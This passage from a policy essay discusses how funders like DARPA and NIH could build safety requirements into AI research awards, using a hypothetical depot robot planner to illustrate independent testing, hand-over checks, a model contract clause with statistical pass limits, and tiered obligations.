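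The best-known example of a fixed share is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, which finished in 2003. Its American funders set aside 3% to 5% of their budgets for research on ethical, legal and social implications. The money created an academic field that studied questions such as who may see a person's genetic test results. Critics say the research had little effect on policy, partly because no official had to act on the findings. In 2008 Congress did ban health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, but it is hard to tell how much the research contributed.

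Accountants can easily check whether a team has spent 5% on safety, but not whether it spent the money well. If each team decides what to study, the team with the map fault may spend its share on protecting the robot's radio from hackers, which is worthwhile but wouldn't stop the robot from driving into the person in the aisle.

A fixed share is therefore best used to pay for the other designs. It also protects safety work from a manager who needs to save money late in a programme, when testing is often the easiest thing to cut.

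### Independent testers

Independent testers have more reason to look for the map fault than the people who wrote the planner do. They might move shelves without updating the map, or put a dummy on the floor of an aisle that the map shows as empty. DARPA has used separate evaluators to test detectors of faked media, and IARPA has used them to test detectors of sabotaged models.

The testers' independence depends on who employs them and who receives their report. In the 1970s, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had a conflict of interest because it regulated research it also funded. Walters thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well but sees good arguments for separating funding from regulation. A DARPA manager who invented the robot programme wants it to succeed, so the testers should also report to somebody else, such as the agency's director.

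A team could evade the test by submitting a slow, cautious version of its planner and publishing a faster one later. The testers can prevent this by testing the exact code that the team will release. They also need enough information about the code to know where to look for failures, and companies may resist sharing it if they consider the code a trade secret. The supply of good testers is also limited, so an agency with hundreds of projects would have to reserve them for software that is likely to be used.

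### A check when industry takes over

The depot robots work among trained staff in marked aisles. If a company sells the same planner to supermarkets, the robots will have to work around toddlers and shopping trolleys. A requirement could therefore include a check at hand-over on whether the earlier tests still apply. The Institute for Progress wants DARPA to use its additional questions at this point as well.

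The institute gives the example of commercial GPS receivers, which have limits on speed and altitude that make them harder to use in missiles. It credits these limits to DARPA's foresight, but export-control rules enforce them. Without a similar rule, the company that buys the robot planner could remove any restriction DARPA had added.

DARPA would also have to know when a hand-over happens. The Government Accountability Office first complained about the agency's records of technology transfer in 1974, and the Congressional Research Service was still reporting the problem in 2021. Managers are responsible for transfers, but the accountability office says they lack the training to handle them well. DARPA does not normally own the inventions it pays for, so it would need to include the check in the original award.

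Even a careful check would miss many of the usual routes from research to product, because nobody hands anything over when a student joins a company or an engineer reads a paper. For open-source software, the check should take place at release, because that is the funder's last chance to insist on a warning.

### A model clause

The designs work better in combination. For the depot programme, DARPA could put a clause like this one in the solicitation:

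> Each team will submit its planner to an independent evaluator in months 12 and 24. The evaluator will run it on 10,000 simulated trips that the team has not seen. These will include outdated maps, failed sensors and people who step or kneel in the robot's path. A violation is any contact with a person, or any movement more than one second after an order to stop. To pass, a planner must complete at least 9,000 trips with no more than four violations. A team that fails may submit a corrected planner once, within 60 days. DARPA will not fund the next phase of a team that fails twice. Every team will publish its scores and the known causes of its violations with its software.

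The map fault would probably show up. If 500 of the trips combine an outdated map with a person in the aisle, and the faulty planner hits the person in a tenth of them, that makes about 50 violations, far above the limit. The evaluator must first remove any trip on which no robot could have stopped in time, or the test would penalise every team for unavoidable collisions.

The limit is four because even a good planner can commit violations by chance. A planner that averages one violation in 10,000 trips has a 63% chance of at least one during the test, so it would usually fail if the limit were zero. With a limit of four, it passes more than 99% of the time. A planner that is ten times worse, with one violation in 1,000 trips, has about a 3% chance of passing, or about 6% with the second attempt. These figures assume that violations occur independently.

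The minimum of 9,000 completed trips is needed because a robot could otherwise avoid hitting anyone by never moving. Keeping the trips secret makes it harder to tune a planner to them, and the evaluator could add a type of disturbance that the solicitation does not mention. The simulation may still differ from the real world, for example in how far a loaded robot slides on a wet floor. A few hundred physical trials with dummies could expose such errors, though they would be too few to measure how often rare violations occur.

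The fastest planner might fail, and its manager would be tempted to make an exception. DARPA could require its director to sign a written explanation for any exception. An AI clause could be included in any type of award. The 2026 policy on dangerous biology requires agencies to put its conditions into every contract, grant, cooperative agreement and "other transaction".

### Exempting theory and tightening the duty later

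The same clause would make no sense for a mathematician who proves how long a planner needs to find a route. The 2026 biology policy makes a similar distinction. It does not cover most purely computational work, even the design of new organisms, until someone plans to create the organism. AI has no such step between design and use. A company can download a published planner and install it in a robot the same afternoon, so the exemption should depend on whether a project produces software that other people can run.

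NIH is also trying to match its requirements more closely to risk. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy that would cover more kinds of hazard but reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Under the draft, one member of a university's safety committee could approve certain routine experiments on behalf of the whole committee, according to NIH's comparison of the existing and proposed rules (2026). NIH had not adopted the draft by late November.

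For the robot planner, the requirement could grow in steps. The mathematician would only have to state that her project will produce no usable software. A student who publishes experimental code would list its known weaknesses. The 10,000-trip test would apply once a planner is about to control a real robot or a team releases it for others to build on. Before a depot or supermarket relies on the planner, independent testers would try it in the conditions at that site.

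The pass mark would also have to become stricter. A fleet that makes 100 trips a day and has one violation per 10,000 trips would have a violation about every 100 days. That rate would be unacceptable in a supermarket, though it is tolerable in a simulator full of deliberately difficult situations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million simulated trips without a violation. It makes little sense to demand this of a research team that may soon abandon its design.

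Each step needs a trigger that is hard to dispute, such as the first run on a physical robot, the first public release or the first outside user. Otherwise a team could call its prototype "theory" for years. Spot checks would also help. If DARPA audited a quarter of exemption claims each year and always recognised false ones, a team that made the same false claim three years in a row would have a 58% chance of being caught. The agency could also hold back the last payment until it receives the list of known weaknesses, because it has little left to withhold once the grant has ended.
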